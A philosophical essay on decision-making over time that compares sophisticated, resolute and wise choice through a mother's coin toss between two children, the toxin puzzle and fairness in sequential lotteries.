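Backward induction gives no answer when the agent will be indifferent between two options. Suppose the mother expects a single offer of a re-run, at exactly $2. Once Abigail has won, the mother will be equally happy to keep the result or pay for the re-run. Before the toss, however, she strongly prefers to keep it. Consistent planning therefore adds the rule that an agent that is indifferent at one node does what it preferred at the node before. By this rule the mother keeps the result, although she would have paid for a re-run at $1.99.

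The extra rule can't be replaced by letting the agent delete either of two tied options, even though the agent will not care which one it takes. The tree would then have to be worth the same to the mother whichever option she deleted. Before the toss, she would have to be indifferent between keeping the result for nothing and paying $2 to replace it with another toss, and she isn't. Siniscalchi proves that, under conditions that nearly all the standard models meet, allowing either option to be deleted forces the agent to be dynamically consistent, which would rule out the preferences that sophisticated choice is supposed to handle.

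### A game among successive selves

Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income from an estate and knows he will be the next to die. The eldest can set up a trust that his successors cannot break, or he can be especially generous to his favourites while he is still in charge.

On this picture, sophisticated choice is the solution to a non-cooperative game between the agent's successive selves, who cannot make binding agreements with one another. Each self does what it prefers, given what the later ones will do. Karni and Safra also treated sophisticated choice as a game of this kind.

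The comparison suggests a serious objection, because players in such games can all end up worse off than they needed to be. Imagine a man who can exercise on each of four days. Exercising costs him 3 units of effort that day and makes him feel better by 4 units the next day. He counts today's costs and benefits in full and later ones at half. On the fourth day, exercising would cost him 3 and bring a benefit that he values at only 2, so he will not do it. The same holds on each earlier day, since nothing he does will change what he does later. A sophisticated man therefore never exercises. But compare how he would value exercising on all four days, relative to never exercising:

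| When he makes the comparison | Today | Later days, at half weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −3 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Day 2 | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| Day 3 | +1 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Day 4 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

Every day he would rather exercise daily than never, yet he never exercises. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent's successive selves should cooperate to avoid such results. The mother's loss is less clear because, although before the toss she would rather keep the first result, on the last date she gets the re-run she then wants.

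A defender of sophisticated choice can answer that the man cannot carry out the better plan, because he would have to exercise on the fourth day, when he would rather not and has already had the benefit of the previous day's exercise. The main attraction of the view is that it never requires agents to act against their preferences at the time, only to predict those preferences correctly and do the best they can.

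Siniscalchi objects to describing the mother as a series of selves. If she is a series of different people, it is unclear whose interests should decide whether to ban second tosses, and Strotz himself concluded that the idea of respecting a consumer's choices has no meaning in such cases. If she is one person who ranks decision trees, then before the first toss she wants the ban. Siniscalchi's axioms show that one can define sophisticated choice without dividing her into selves, but they don't settle whose interests count. She will object to the ban once Abigail has won, and it takes a further argument to show that her earlier ranking should prevail.

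Bradley and Stefánsson question the prediction itself. In their example, someone can give a good to one person or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it, though the winner of the toss bears a small loss. She prefers the toss because it is fairer. But once the coin has landed, she can no longer use it to treat anyone fairly, and giving the whole good to the first person avoids the loss. If she foresees doing this, she does not toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people regularly toss coins to treat one another fairly and then abide by the result.

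Their doubt applies to the mother too. She expects to pay for the last re-run because she assumes that she will then consider only what can still happen. If she would in fact abide by a fair toss, that prediction is wrong, and a sophisticated mother who knew this would toss once, hand over the treat and pay nothing.

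## Resolute choice: keeping the plan after the result is known

To stick to the result of her toss, the mother must give Abigail the treat, even though tossing again would give her the even chance she preferred at the start. This violates separability, so supporters of resolute choice reject that principle.

Machina argued that Benjamin's lost chance still affects what is best for the mother now, so she doesn't want to toss again. McClennen argued that even if she does want to, she should keep her plan, because agents who keep their plans do better than agents who don't.

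### Putting the lost chance back

Machina proposed that an agent should keep the whole tree in view at every node. As Lotito sets out his rule, the agent inserts each option into the original gamble at the place where the node stands, then values that whole gamble with the preferences it had at the start. Suppose that the agent had a chance *q* of getting a prize *x* and never reaching the node. At the node, it values an option *Z* as

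*V*(*x* with probability *q*, *Z* with probability 1 − *q*),

where *V* is the function that ranked gambles at the start.

Someone with the usual Allais preferences can then keep his plan in both of the Allais trees. In each, he reaches a choice between a sure $1 million and a gamble on $5 million. If the other branch would have paid $1 million, he compares a certain $1 million with the riskier option in Allais's first choice, and he takes the sure million. If the other branch would have paid nothing, he compares an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million, and he takes the gamble. He must answer yes to Raiffa's first question, because his choice after drawing a white ball depends on the prize for an orange one.

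To apply the rule to the mother, we need a function that favours even chances. A simple one is

*V*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is Abigail's overall chance of getting the treat. Giving the treat to either child outright has a value of 0, and a fair toss has a value of 0.25, the highest possible. Now suppose that Abigail has won. If the mother looked only ahead, she would compare *V*(1) = 0 with *V*(1/2) = 0.25 and toss again. By Machina's rule, she must also include the half chance that Benjamin would have won and kept the treat:

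- If she keeps the result, *p* = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1/2, and *V* = 0.25.
- If she tosses again, *p* = ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 1/4, and *V* = 0.1875.

So she gives Abigail the treat, and she wants to. Bradley and Stefánsson use the same unequal chances, a quarter for Abigail and three-quarters for Benjamin, to explain why she should not toss again.

The mother would pay $2 to replace a certain result with a fair toss, so a difference of 0.25 in *V* is worth $2 to her. Planning to toss again only if Abigail wins is less fair than keeping the first result, whoever wins, and is therefore worth 50 cents less to her. She would carry out the second toss only half the time, so if she values a chance of money at its average payout, Benjamin would have to pay her more than $1 for that toss.

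In *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) point out that the problem is worse if the decision maker slightly prefers one of the two results. Let *V*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) + 0.02*p*, so that the mother slightly favours Abigail. Suppose that Benjamin wins and that no second toss is possible. If the mother looks only ahead, she will give the treat to Abigail, because that is worth 0.02 and letting Benjamin keep it is worth 0. The toss was then a sham, since Abigail would have got the treat however the coin fell. By Machina's rule, letting Benjamin keep the treat is worth 0.26 and giving it to Abigail is worth 0.02, so the mother abides by the toss.

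### A wasteful plan that passes the same test

These calculations assume that the mother would have let Benjamin keep the treat if he had won. If she believes she would have tossed again even then, the rule gives a different answer. The table shows her options after Abigail has won, with the original *V* and a free second toss.

| What she would have done if Benjamin had won | Keep Abigail's win | Toss again |
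|---|---|---|
| Let him keep the treat | *p* = 1/2, *V* = 0.25 | *p* = 1/4, *V* = 0.1875 |
| Toss again | *p* = 3/4, *V* = 0.1875 | *p* = 1/2, *V* = 0.25 |

In the second row, she should toss again, because keeping the result would favour Abigail. If Benjamin wins, the same reasoning applies with the names swapped. So a mother who expects to toss again after either result will find at each node that tossing again is best.

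Charging 50 cents for the second toss does not change this. Always tossing again is worth $2 for its fairness minus the 50 cents, or $1.50. If she instead kept the result only when Abigail won, she would save 25 cents on average but lose 50 cents' worth of fairness, leaving $1.25. She therefore pays for the second toss, although keeping the first result, whoever won, would have been worth the full $2.

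Dekel and colleagues apply the rule to players in a game who choose between strategies at random. Once a player knows which strategy she has drawn, she values switching to another as if she had planned the switch from the start, with the rest of her plan unchanged. They prove that a player whose plan was the best available will never want to switch. But the rule tests only one change at a time, so a player may also have no wish to switch from an inferior plan if she could improve it only by changing two things at once.

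The mother has to compare whole plans at the start to rule out the wasteful one. If she did so and remembers deciding to keep either result, she knows that the first row of the table describes her situation. A mother who never made a plan has no such memory, and would have to compare the plans after the toss as if it were still the start.

She can't avoid the comparison by working backwards from the last choice, because the value of each option there depends on what she would have done on the other branch. Dekel and colleagues show that Machina's approach conflicts with backward induction in games too. In their example game, the second player knows what the first has done, but there are still three equilibria (combinations of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone).

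### Doing better by one's own lights

Lotito treats McClennen's resolute agent and Machina's as the same kind, since both carry out the original plan. But a mother who follows Machina's rule doesn't want to toss the coin again, while one who is resolute in McClennen's sense may have to resist wanting to.

McClennen defended this with a practical test taken from Hume. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that, under this test, a principle is a requirement of rational choice only if agents who violate it pursue their own aims less effectively than they could have. McClennen then compared agents who have the same preferences but make their later choices in different ways. Of the naive, sophisticated and resolute mothers, only the resolute one avoids paying for re-runs, and she does so without a commitment device. She is better off because she violates separability, so by McClennen's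 test separability is not a requirement of rationality.

Someone might grant all this and still doubt that the mother will refuse the re-run when the time comes. McClennen's answer was that an agent can plausibly be resolute when failing to be so would leave both its earlier and its later selves worse off. Lotito illustrates this with a game in which player A can stop at the first date, player B at the second, and A again at the third. The two players can also stand for one person whose preferences change and then change back. From best to worst, they rank the results as follows:

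- *Player A:* stop at the third date, never stop, stop at the first, stop at the second.
- *Player B:* never stop, stop at the first date, stop at the second, stop at the third.

At the third date, A would stop. B foresees this and would stop at the second date to prevent it. A foresees that and stops at the first date. Yet both would rather never stop than stop at the first date, and they can achieve this if B trusts A and A gives up the chance to stop at the third date. Lotito also finds games in which two results are better for both players than the sophisticated one. McClennen's condition does not determine which of the two to pick, so the players, or the successive selves, would have to bargain.

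The man who never exercises meets the condition, since all his selves lose if he fails to be resolute. But he is still tempted to skip on the fourth day, because skipping is then worth 4 to him and keeping the plan is worth 3, compared with never exercising.

The mother does not clearly meet the condition. If she compares her options afresh on the twelfth date, the re-run is worth $1.50 more to her than the result she has, so her later self loses nothing by abandoning the plan. McClennen's comparison of the three mothers favours resoluteness when we judge them from the start, but the mother's later self needs a reason to judge from there too. Machina's reason is that the chance Benjamin has already had still counts.

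### The toxin puzzle

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier thought that a resolute agent should sometimes keep a plan even when carrying it out brings no benefit. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described such a case in 1983, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You receive the money tomorrow morning and keep it whether or not you drink. You may not arrange outside incentives or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

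Most people would gladly be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon, whether you get the money will already be settled, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you foresee tonight that you will have no reason to drink it, you will expect not to, and presumably you can't intend to do something you are confident you won't do. A sophisticated agent foresees this and so does not get the money.

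Gauthier and McClennen held that it is rational to drink the toxin. On their view, a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves his concerns, even if this means not always choosing the act that best serves them. Someone who always chooses the best act can't form the intention to drink, so he misses the million. He would get the million and a day's illness if he stuck to plans he did well to adopt. A rational person therefore sticks to such plans, which here means drinking.

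But an advantageous way of choosing may still be irrational. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so the threats no longer work on him. He was right to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Gauthier's defenders could reply that the drugged man has stopped deliberating, while the person who drinks the toxin is still following a procedure he can endorse. The critic will say that he endorses the procedure because of the money, and drinking the toxin does nothing to get him the money.

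The philosopher Michael Bratman defended a more limited kind of resoluteness. He thought there is a general rational pressure to keep a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He also thought planners should consider how they will see matters when the plan is complete and, other things equal, should not change it in a way they will later regret.

This no-regret condition applies to a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that runs an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money and move up. If he always does, he ends up in excruciating pain that he would not accept for a fortune. Suppose he plans to stop at a comfortable setting. If he abandons the plan for one more payment,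 the same reasoning will lead him to abandon the next plan too, and he will eventually regret it. By Bratman's condition, he should stop where he planned to.

Someone who has the million and pours away the toxin has nothing to regret, so Bratman's condition gives him no reason to drink. It therefore doesn't help him form the intention the night before. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers agree that Quinn's man should resist moving up, but they don't agree in the same way about drinking the toxin. People who find it absurd to drink can therefore reject Gauthier's view and still accept Bratman's.

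Bratman's version is enough to give the mother a reason to turn down a paid re-run. If she paid for one, one child would still have the treat and she would be 50 cents poorer. She doesn't mind which child has it, so she would wish she had kept to her plan. She might regret paying for the first toss for the same reason, but Bratman's condition applies only to departures from a plan. If the second toss is free, she may have nothing to regret, and her reason to refuse must come from the general pressure to keep a plan.

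Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, also philosophers, doubt that such cases call for plans. Someone who breaks off writing a memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second and still finish. He has to stop early enough to finish, but no particular second is the right one, and he needn't choose one in advance. He only needs to sometimes do something other than what would be best at that moment. That could explain why the mother should stop before she has spent $6, but not why she should refuse the first re-run.

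### Foresight without separability

A mother who plans to keep the result and then gives in to Benjamin gains nothing from the plan. She needs to predict her choice correctly, as a sophisticated mother does, but without assuming that the past won't influence it. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, proposed a way to do both, which he called wise choice.

A wise agent works backwards from the last choice but predicts that choice differently. A wise mother supposes that she has tossed a fair coin, that Abigail has won, and that Benjamin is asking for another toss. She asks which option she prefers on that supposition. If she prefers to keep the result, she predicts that she will keep it, so she tosses once and pays nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson regard people who abide by a coin toss in this way as wise choosers.

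*Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz 2020) explains that wise choice rejects reduction as well as separability. A resolute agent picks the best plan from a list as though the order of the choices made no difference, whereas a wise agent allows that the order may matter, because she may be unwilling to carry out the best plan when the time comes. If the mother would still prefer a second toss when she supposes that Abigail has won the first, she has to plan around that preference just as a sophisticated mother would. Wise choice therefore saves her the 50 cents only if she cares about the chance Benjamin has had.

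Rabinowicz also asks whether wise choice is sophisticated choice under another description. If giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss counts as a different option from giving it to her without a toss, a sophisticated mother can reach the same plan by ordinary backward induction. He accepts that one can redescribe the problem this way but thinks the redescription has drawbacks and limits.

### How much separability to give up

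An agent can reject separability without giving the past as much weight as the mother does. Gul and Lantto proposed a weaker condition, under which the best option at the start stays acceptable if it is still available and nothing new has appeared. This condition allows resolute choice, but it rules out any function that, like *p*(1 − *p*), has equal values at two points and a higher value between them.

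Some Allais preferences meet Gul and Lantto's condition. Gul and Lantto prove that an agent meets it if and only if the agent acts as if it had a separate utility function for each tree and maximised expected utility within that tree. Such an agent might give more weight to avoiding a zero payout in the tree where the other branch pays $1 million than in the tree where the other branch pays nothing. It plans to take the sure million in the first tree and the gamble in the second. It keeps the same utility function after the chance event, so it carries out both plans. Since it maximises expected utility within each tree, it also never pays for a re-run after winning the best prize.

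So an agent can violate separability as the Allais choices require without being tempted to keep tossing forever. The mother's defenders have to show that her case is special. Gul and Lantto's condition is plausible for someone gambling for themselves. The mother has the same options as before the toss, but Benjamin has had a chance and lost it.

### Acting against a preference

A critic of McClennen will say that the resolute mother behaves irrationally at the end. She would rather toss again, and tossing again would harm nobody, yet she hands over the treat because of an earlier decision. To the critic, this may look much like honouring a sunk cost.

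Machina's followers can reject the description, because the mother wants a toss when none has taken place and wants Abigail to have the treat once Abigail has won a fair toss. McClennen has to accept the description in at least some cases and defend the mother's conduct by the results of the whole plan. That defence will persuade someone who judges rationality by how well an agent does over a whole decision tree, but someone who judges each act by what it can still achieve has no reason to accept it. The toxin puzzle shows this disagreement clearly, because drinking the toxin achieves nothing.

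Another worry is that nobody can act against their strongest preference, so a person who appears resolute has just changed what they want. Rabinowicz describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to the plan. Bratman has also moved in this direction, suggesting in work published in 2014 and 2018 that when rationality requires someone to keep a plan they would rather abandon, there may be rational pressure on them to change the preference.

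If that is right, the resolute mother never acts against her preference at the time. Resolute choice is still a substantive idea, because her new preference depends on what has happened. She prefers to give Abigail the treat after a fair toss but would prefer to toss a coin if there had been no toss, although the options ahead are the same, and this violates separability. Her preference also comes from the plan itself, while the addict's comes from a drug he would have been better off never taking.

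It is harder to say whether people can do this without help. The encyclopedia suggests that someone might succeed in intending to drink the toxin because of a superstitious fear of being jinxed if he took the money and didn't drink. It also describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal that people could let one act stand for many. A mother who let the first re-run stand for all twelve would see it as costing $6 and refuse. Both people would keep their plans by changing what they believed or cared about, so neither case shows that having a plan is enough to make someone follow it.

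An observer also couldn't easily tell a resolute mother from a naive one before the toss. Both assign the full $2 value to a decision tree that leaves them free to toss again after seeing the result, and neither will pay for a commitment device. Their behavior differs only when Benjamin asks for another toss.

### When to drop the plan

Resolute agents also need to know when to abandon a plan, as the mother should if she learns of Abigail's nut allergy. The main accounts allow for this. On Bratman's account, an agent is under pressure to keep a plan only while there is no problem with it, and Gauthier and McClennen defend keeping plans that the agent did well to adopt.

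Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case in which it seems an agent may drop a plan without learning anything the plan did not cover. Of 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or green in unknown proportions. Chance first determines whether the draw will be from the green balls or from the rest. If it is from the green balls, you win a prize. If it is from the rest, you bet on red or black and win if you are right.

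| Bet | Chance of winning, judged at the start | Chance of winning, once green is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Black | exactly 2/3 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red | between 1/3 and 1 | between 1/3 and 1 |

Someone who prefers known chances plans to bet on black. Once green is ruled out, black no longer offers a known chance, and its best and worst cases are both worse than red's. She made her plan knowing this might happen, so if she is resolute, she still bets on black. Bradley and Stefánsson object that she refuses to take account of a change in her information, even though she cares about what she knows of her chances.

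However, dropping the plan can reduce the chance of winning. The guesser in Siniscalchi's card example faces the same kind of change once she has seen the signal. If she then guesses against it, her chance of winning, judged from the start, is 20%, compared with 80% if she is resolute and follows the signal.

Bradley and Stefánsson treat the mother differently from the person betting on black because they see a lasting gain in her case. Her toss gave each child an equal chance, and she would spoil that if she tossed again only because Abigail had won. The bettor would take nothing from anyone by switching to red. On this view, the mother should keep her plan for the children's sake, so her reason to refuse a second toss depends on whether a chance itself benefits the child who has it.

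## Counting fairness and chances as part of the outcome

So far the mother has counted only two results, Abigail getting the treat and Benjamin getting it, and she finds them equally good. If she cares about fairness, this list is incomplete, because it doesn't distinguish a treat that Abigail won in a fair toss from one that her mother gave her after ignoring a toss. Some philosophers think the whole puzzle comes from this omission. They argue that once the mother describes the results properly, she can consider only the future, maximise expected utility and still refuse to toss again.

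### Diamond against Harsanyi

In his 1955 argument for utilitarianism, Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of each individual, and of an impartial planner who chooses for everyone, satisfy expected utility theory. He also assumed that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are. It follows that the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

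Diamond rejected the assumption about the planner. Expected utility theory implies a condition called state dominance: if two options have equally good results however the world turns out, the options are equally good. The mother's options look like this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pick Abigail | Abigail gets it | Abigail gets it |
| Pick Benjamin | Benjamin gets it | Benjamin gets it |
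| Toss the coin | Abigail gets it | Benjamin gets it |

She is indifferent between the results in each column, so by state dominance the three options are equally good. The argument doesn't depend on the probability of heads, so it also implies that a fair coin is no better than one that lands heads nine times in ten.

State dominance is much weaker than the independence axiom. Some theories that allow the Allais choices still imply state dominance, so the mother departs further from expected utility theory than Allais's gamblers need to. Diamond was willing to accept the condition for individuals, who may reasonably care only about where they end up, but he thought a society could also care about how it reaches its decisions.

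Bradley and Stefánsson reply to the argument from state dominance by including the children's chances in the table's outcomes. The toss then gives each child a half chance in both columns, while picking a child gives that child the whole chance and the other none. The mother can be indifferent about who has the treat and still care how she spreads the chances. They claim only that rationality permits her to prefer an equal spread, not that it requires her to.

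### A fuller list of results

The philosopher John Broome found a way to keep both state dominance and the preference for the toss. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he proposed that two results should count as different whenever some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The mother treats Benjamin unfairly if she picks Abigail without a toss, but not if Abigail wins a fair one. That is a good reason to prefer the second result, so the mother should list the two separately.

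She would pay $2 to replace a certain result with a fair toss, which suggests these values:

| Result | Extra value to the mother |
|---|---|
| A child gets the treat because she picked that child | $0 |
| A child gets the treat by winning the first toss | $2 |
| A child gets the treat by winning a second toss, after she set the first aside | *s* |

The toss is now worth ½ × $2 + ½ × $2 = $2, and picking a child is worth nothing. The toss is no better than either of its results, so the mother's preference for tossing no longer conflicts with expected utility theory. Once Abigail has won, keeping the result is worth $2 and tossing again is worth *s* minus the price. If *s* is no more than $2, the money pump fails because the mother never pays for a re-run to get the fairness that Abigail's win already has.

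This works even if *s* is exactly $2, meaning a second toss is as fair as the first. But the mother would then be indifferent between accepting and refusing a free re-run, and Benjamin could keep asking. She has a reason to refuse him only if she thinks *s* is less than $2. The fuller list lets her record that judgement, but she still needs grounds for it.

The fuller list also causes a problem for the usual derivations of expected utility, which require an agent to rank every gamble built from the listed results, and for Hammond's theorem, which covers every finite tree. Nobody can build a tree in which Abigail is certain to get the treat by winning a fair toss, because a toss she was certain to win would not be fair. If the mother declines to rank impossible gambles, the proofs no longer show that she must maximise expected utility. She can still do the calculation above, but she needs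 another reason to think it is the right one.

### What the loser receives

Broome's 1990 theory of fairness offers one account of what Benjamin gets from a toss he loses. As *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) explains, Broome holds that a person has a claim to a good when she is owed it for reasons of fairness. Claims are comparative, so if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright ignores the other's claim. A lottery gives each patient what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the kidney itself. When claims are slightly unequal, he proposes a lottery weighted by their strength. He thinks that if equal claims call for equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance.

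Bradley and Stefánsson treat a chance as a good in its own right, with diminishing marginal value. Each further increase in someone's chance of getting the treat is worth less than the one before, so a half chance is worth more than half the value of the treat. Suppose the treat is worth 10 to either child and a half chance of it is worth 6. Tossing the coin gives the children chances worth 12 in total, while picking a child gives only 10, so the mother would toss even if she cared only about the total.

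The obvious objection is that a chance is valuable only for what it might bring, so Benjamin's half chance became worthless when he lost the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a chance can have intrinsic value too, which does not depend on how the coin lands. They also allow for moral views on which a fair toss is good without being good for either child in particular.

They apply the idea to their case in which the winner of a fair toss bears a small loss because of the toss. Here the person who could have the good outright is called Rosa, and the two people in the toss are called Bill and Grace.

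| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Rosa | Rosa gets 100 | Rosa gets 100 |
| Toss the coin | Bill gets 99 | Grace gets 99 |

Giving the good to Rosa has the better result in both columns. But the toss spreads the chances more evenly, since two people get a half chance instead of one person getting a certainty. If the cost is small enough, a decision maker who cares about chances prefers the toss. (A draw among all three would be more even still, but she doesn't have that option.)

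If the coin lands heads, the decision maker may be tempted to give the good to Rosa after all. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that doing so would destroy the benefit she gave Bill and Grace by tossing the coin. She therefore has good reason to give the good to Bill, and since she can foresee having this reason, she can toss the coin knowing that she will abide by the result.

Whether she has given up separability depends on how she describes the results. She has if she lists only the amounts, because a past benefit then affects her choice. If she also lists the chances she gave people, she is choosing the best result still available, which formally satisfies separability. Bradley and Stefánsson accept either description but admit that the second may go against the idea behind separability. Anyone who uses the second description must also include the chances in the one-shot version of the problem,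 or reduction will fail.

It is less clear that a later act can destroy an earlier chance. If the decision maker was certain to abide by the coin, Bill and Grace each had a half chance, and nothing can change that afterwards. If she was always likely to choose Rosa, they never had a half chance. It may be better to say that a toss does people good only if its result binds the person who tosses, because if she ignores Bill's win, she treats him as though he had never been in the draw.

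### Chances for oneself

Bradley and Stefánsson use the same idea to explain a preference that has nothing to do with fairness. In a thought experiment from 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg predicted that people would prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. Suppose that an urn holds ten balls, each either red or black, in unknown proportions. If you bet on red, your chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. If you let a coin choose the colour, your chance with *r* red balls is

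½ × *r*/10 + ½ × (10 − *r*)/10 = ½,

whatever *r* is. If half a chance is worth more than half the prize, then a definite half chance is worth more than an even gamble between a certain win and a certain loss. Bradley, writing alone in *Ellsberg’s Paradox and the Value of Chances*, took it as strong evidence for this view of chances that it helps to explain both the preference for known chances and the preference for fair lotteries.

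This bettor can face the same problem as the mother. Once the toss has come out in favour of red, her chance of winning is unknown again, and another toss would make it a half again. Bradley and Stefánsson expect such a bettor to want to bet before the coin lands, for example on "red if heads, black if tails". The mother should likewise decide which child gets the treat on heads before she knows how the coin landed.

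However, they don't think a bettor should keep to a plan as the mother should. For the person who planned to bet on black before learning that the ball was not green, they reject reduction instead of separability. In the one-shot version she bets without any news, but in the tree she knows from the start that she will get news before she bets, and that it will make her chance of winning with black uncertain. The plan to bet on black is therefore worth less to her than the matching one-shot bet, so she can choose a different plan.

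They treat the Allais choices the same way. Someone may prefer the certain million because he wants to avoid risk, or because he would regret ending up with nothing when he could have been sure of a million. In both Allais trees, he can avoid the risk and the regret by taking the sure million at the choice node. Once he is there, it makes no difference what the other branch would have paid. So he should plan to take the million in both trees, although he would choose the gamble in the one-shot version of the second.

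The value of chances alone does not easily explain this contrast between the mother and the bettor. If a chance benefits whoever has it, the bettor's two-thirds chance of winning with black benefited her, just as Benjamin's half chance benefited him. A more natural explanation is that the mother owes it to Abigail to respect her win.

### A second toss after either result

Bradley and Stefánsson refuse Benjamin a second toss because it would give him three chances in four overall. This objection applies to his request, since he probably wouldn't have asked for another toss if he had won the first. It doesn't apply to a policy of tossing again whoever wins the first toss, because that leaves the chances even.

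If the second toss costs money, the mother can reject the policy as wasteful, but a free toss wastes only a few seconds. If she announced beforehand that the first toss was for practice and only the second would count, neither child would have grounds to complain. But if she says that the first toss will decide the matter and then tosses again, as she would have done whoever won, Abigail has a grievance, even though the children's chances are the same as with the practice toss.

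We can explain her grievance with an answer that Bradley and Stefánsson credit, in a note, to Nissan-Rozen's *The Value of Chance and the Satisfaction of Claims* (2019). Once the coin has landed, the winner owns the good and has a right to it, so the loser no longer has a claim. Bradley and Stefánsson think this is compatible with their own explanation.

An objection based on Abigail's right to the treat handles some cases better than one based only on overall chances. A practice toss gives her no right to the treat, because her mother never said that it would. A toss that was supposed to settle the matter does give her that right, even if her mother secretly intended to toss again. If Abigail waives her right by cheerfully agreeing to another toss, her mother wrongs nobody by tossing. Benjamin would again have three chances in four overall, so the objection based only on overall chances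 would still apply.

The winner's right gives the mother a reason to set *s* below $2 and refuse even a free re-run. Someone replaying their own gamble has no such reason, since there is no other winner whose right they could violate. Even in the mother's case, one might ask why Abigail has any right to a treat she hasn't yet been given.

### When a later lottery ignores the win

Philosophers have argued about a similar question in a case with higher stakes. Le Blevennec (2023) retells the case in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard in a storm, and the ship has one buoy. The captain holds a fair lottery and B wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, C and D fall in too.

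In *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, Vong (2015) criticised Broome's account of such lotteries and proposed another. As Vong reads Broome, A has had surrogate satisfaction and drops out, and the captain holds a new lottery with equal chances for B, C and D. Vong objects that sailors who fall in later then have twice the overall chance of those who fell in first.

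On Vong's own view, each sailor has a claim to the benefit, which remains even after losing a fair lottery, and a claim to a fair procedure. On this view, the first lottery stopped being fair when C and D fell in, so the captain should ignore its result and hold a new one among all four. Broome replied that this is unfair to B, who could win lottery after lottery as more sailors fell in, lose only the last, and drown.

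Le Blevennec takes up a suggestion of Broome's and gives the previous winner extra weight. In each new lottery, the previous winner also receives the chances that the previous losers would have had.

| Rule for the second lottery | Chances in it for A, B, C, D | Overall chances for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Broome's original account, as Vong reads it | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Vong | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
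| Le Blevennec | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

Vong and Le Blevennec give every sailor the same overall chance, so they disagree only about whether B's win should count for anything.

Vong defends ignoring an earlier lottery win with another case. The only buoy is defective, and will save a sailor but put him through a great deal of stress. B wins it in a lottery. The captain then finds a normal buoy, throws that one to B and gives the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain that he didn't get the buoy he won. Vong concludes that B has a claim to be saved, not to a particular buoy, and that B has no complaint if a later lottery ignores his win.

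Le Blevennec answers that B may have a legitimate complaint but no reason to make it, since he got the better buoy. In her reversed case, B wins a normal buoy, but the captain throws him a defective one and uses the normal one to rescue A. As B lies gasping on the deck beside a calm A, he can fairly ask why he didn't get what he won. In correspondence with her, Vong suggested making the buoys equally good, one red and one blue, since surely nobody would then care who got which. Le Blevennec accepts that, strictly speaking, there is still a reason to give B the red buoy he won, though the captain needn't worry about it. She finds this easier to accept than being unable to explain B's complaint in the reversed case.

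Vong could explain that complaint without appealing to particular buoys, by saying that B won a comfortable rescue and got a stressful one. But this explanation already accepts that winning entitled B to something before the captain threw him anything, and the mother needs the same claim about Abigail.

None of these views supports Benjamin. Vong's reason for setting aside a first result is that new people have arrived with claims of their own, and no new child has asked for the treat. By Le Blevennec's rule, Abigail would enter a second lottery with her own half chance plus Benjamin's, so she would be certain to win. The views differ on the children's chances only if a third child, Clara, turns up before the mother hands over the treat. Vong would then give each of the three children a chance of a third. Le Blevennec would give Abigail two-thirds, Clara a third and Benjamin nothing, which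 also makes each child's chance across both lotteries a third.

### Can redescription save any preference?

If the mother may distinguish results by what led to them, so may other people. Alex, who kept paying to exchange his computers, could say that having A after turning down B is a different result from having A after turning down C, so his preferences don't form a circle. The naive mother could say that a treat won with a fresh toss is better than the same treat won with an earlier one, and then she gets what she wants each time she pays 50 cents. If every difference counts, any behavior is consistent with expected utility theory.

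Broome replies that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home. To show that his preferences aren't circular, Maurice says that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. On Broome's view, Maurice is right, and his preferences are consistent, if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other. Otherwise the two are the same outcome and his preferences are circular.

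Alex's excuse fails this test unless he can explain why it matters which computer he turned down. The naive mother must similarly explain why a fresh toss is better than an earlier one that was just as fair. A mother who refuses to toss again can say that Abigail has a right to what she won, or that a second toss at Benjamin's request would make the children's chances unequal.

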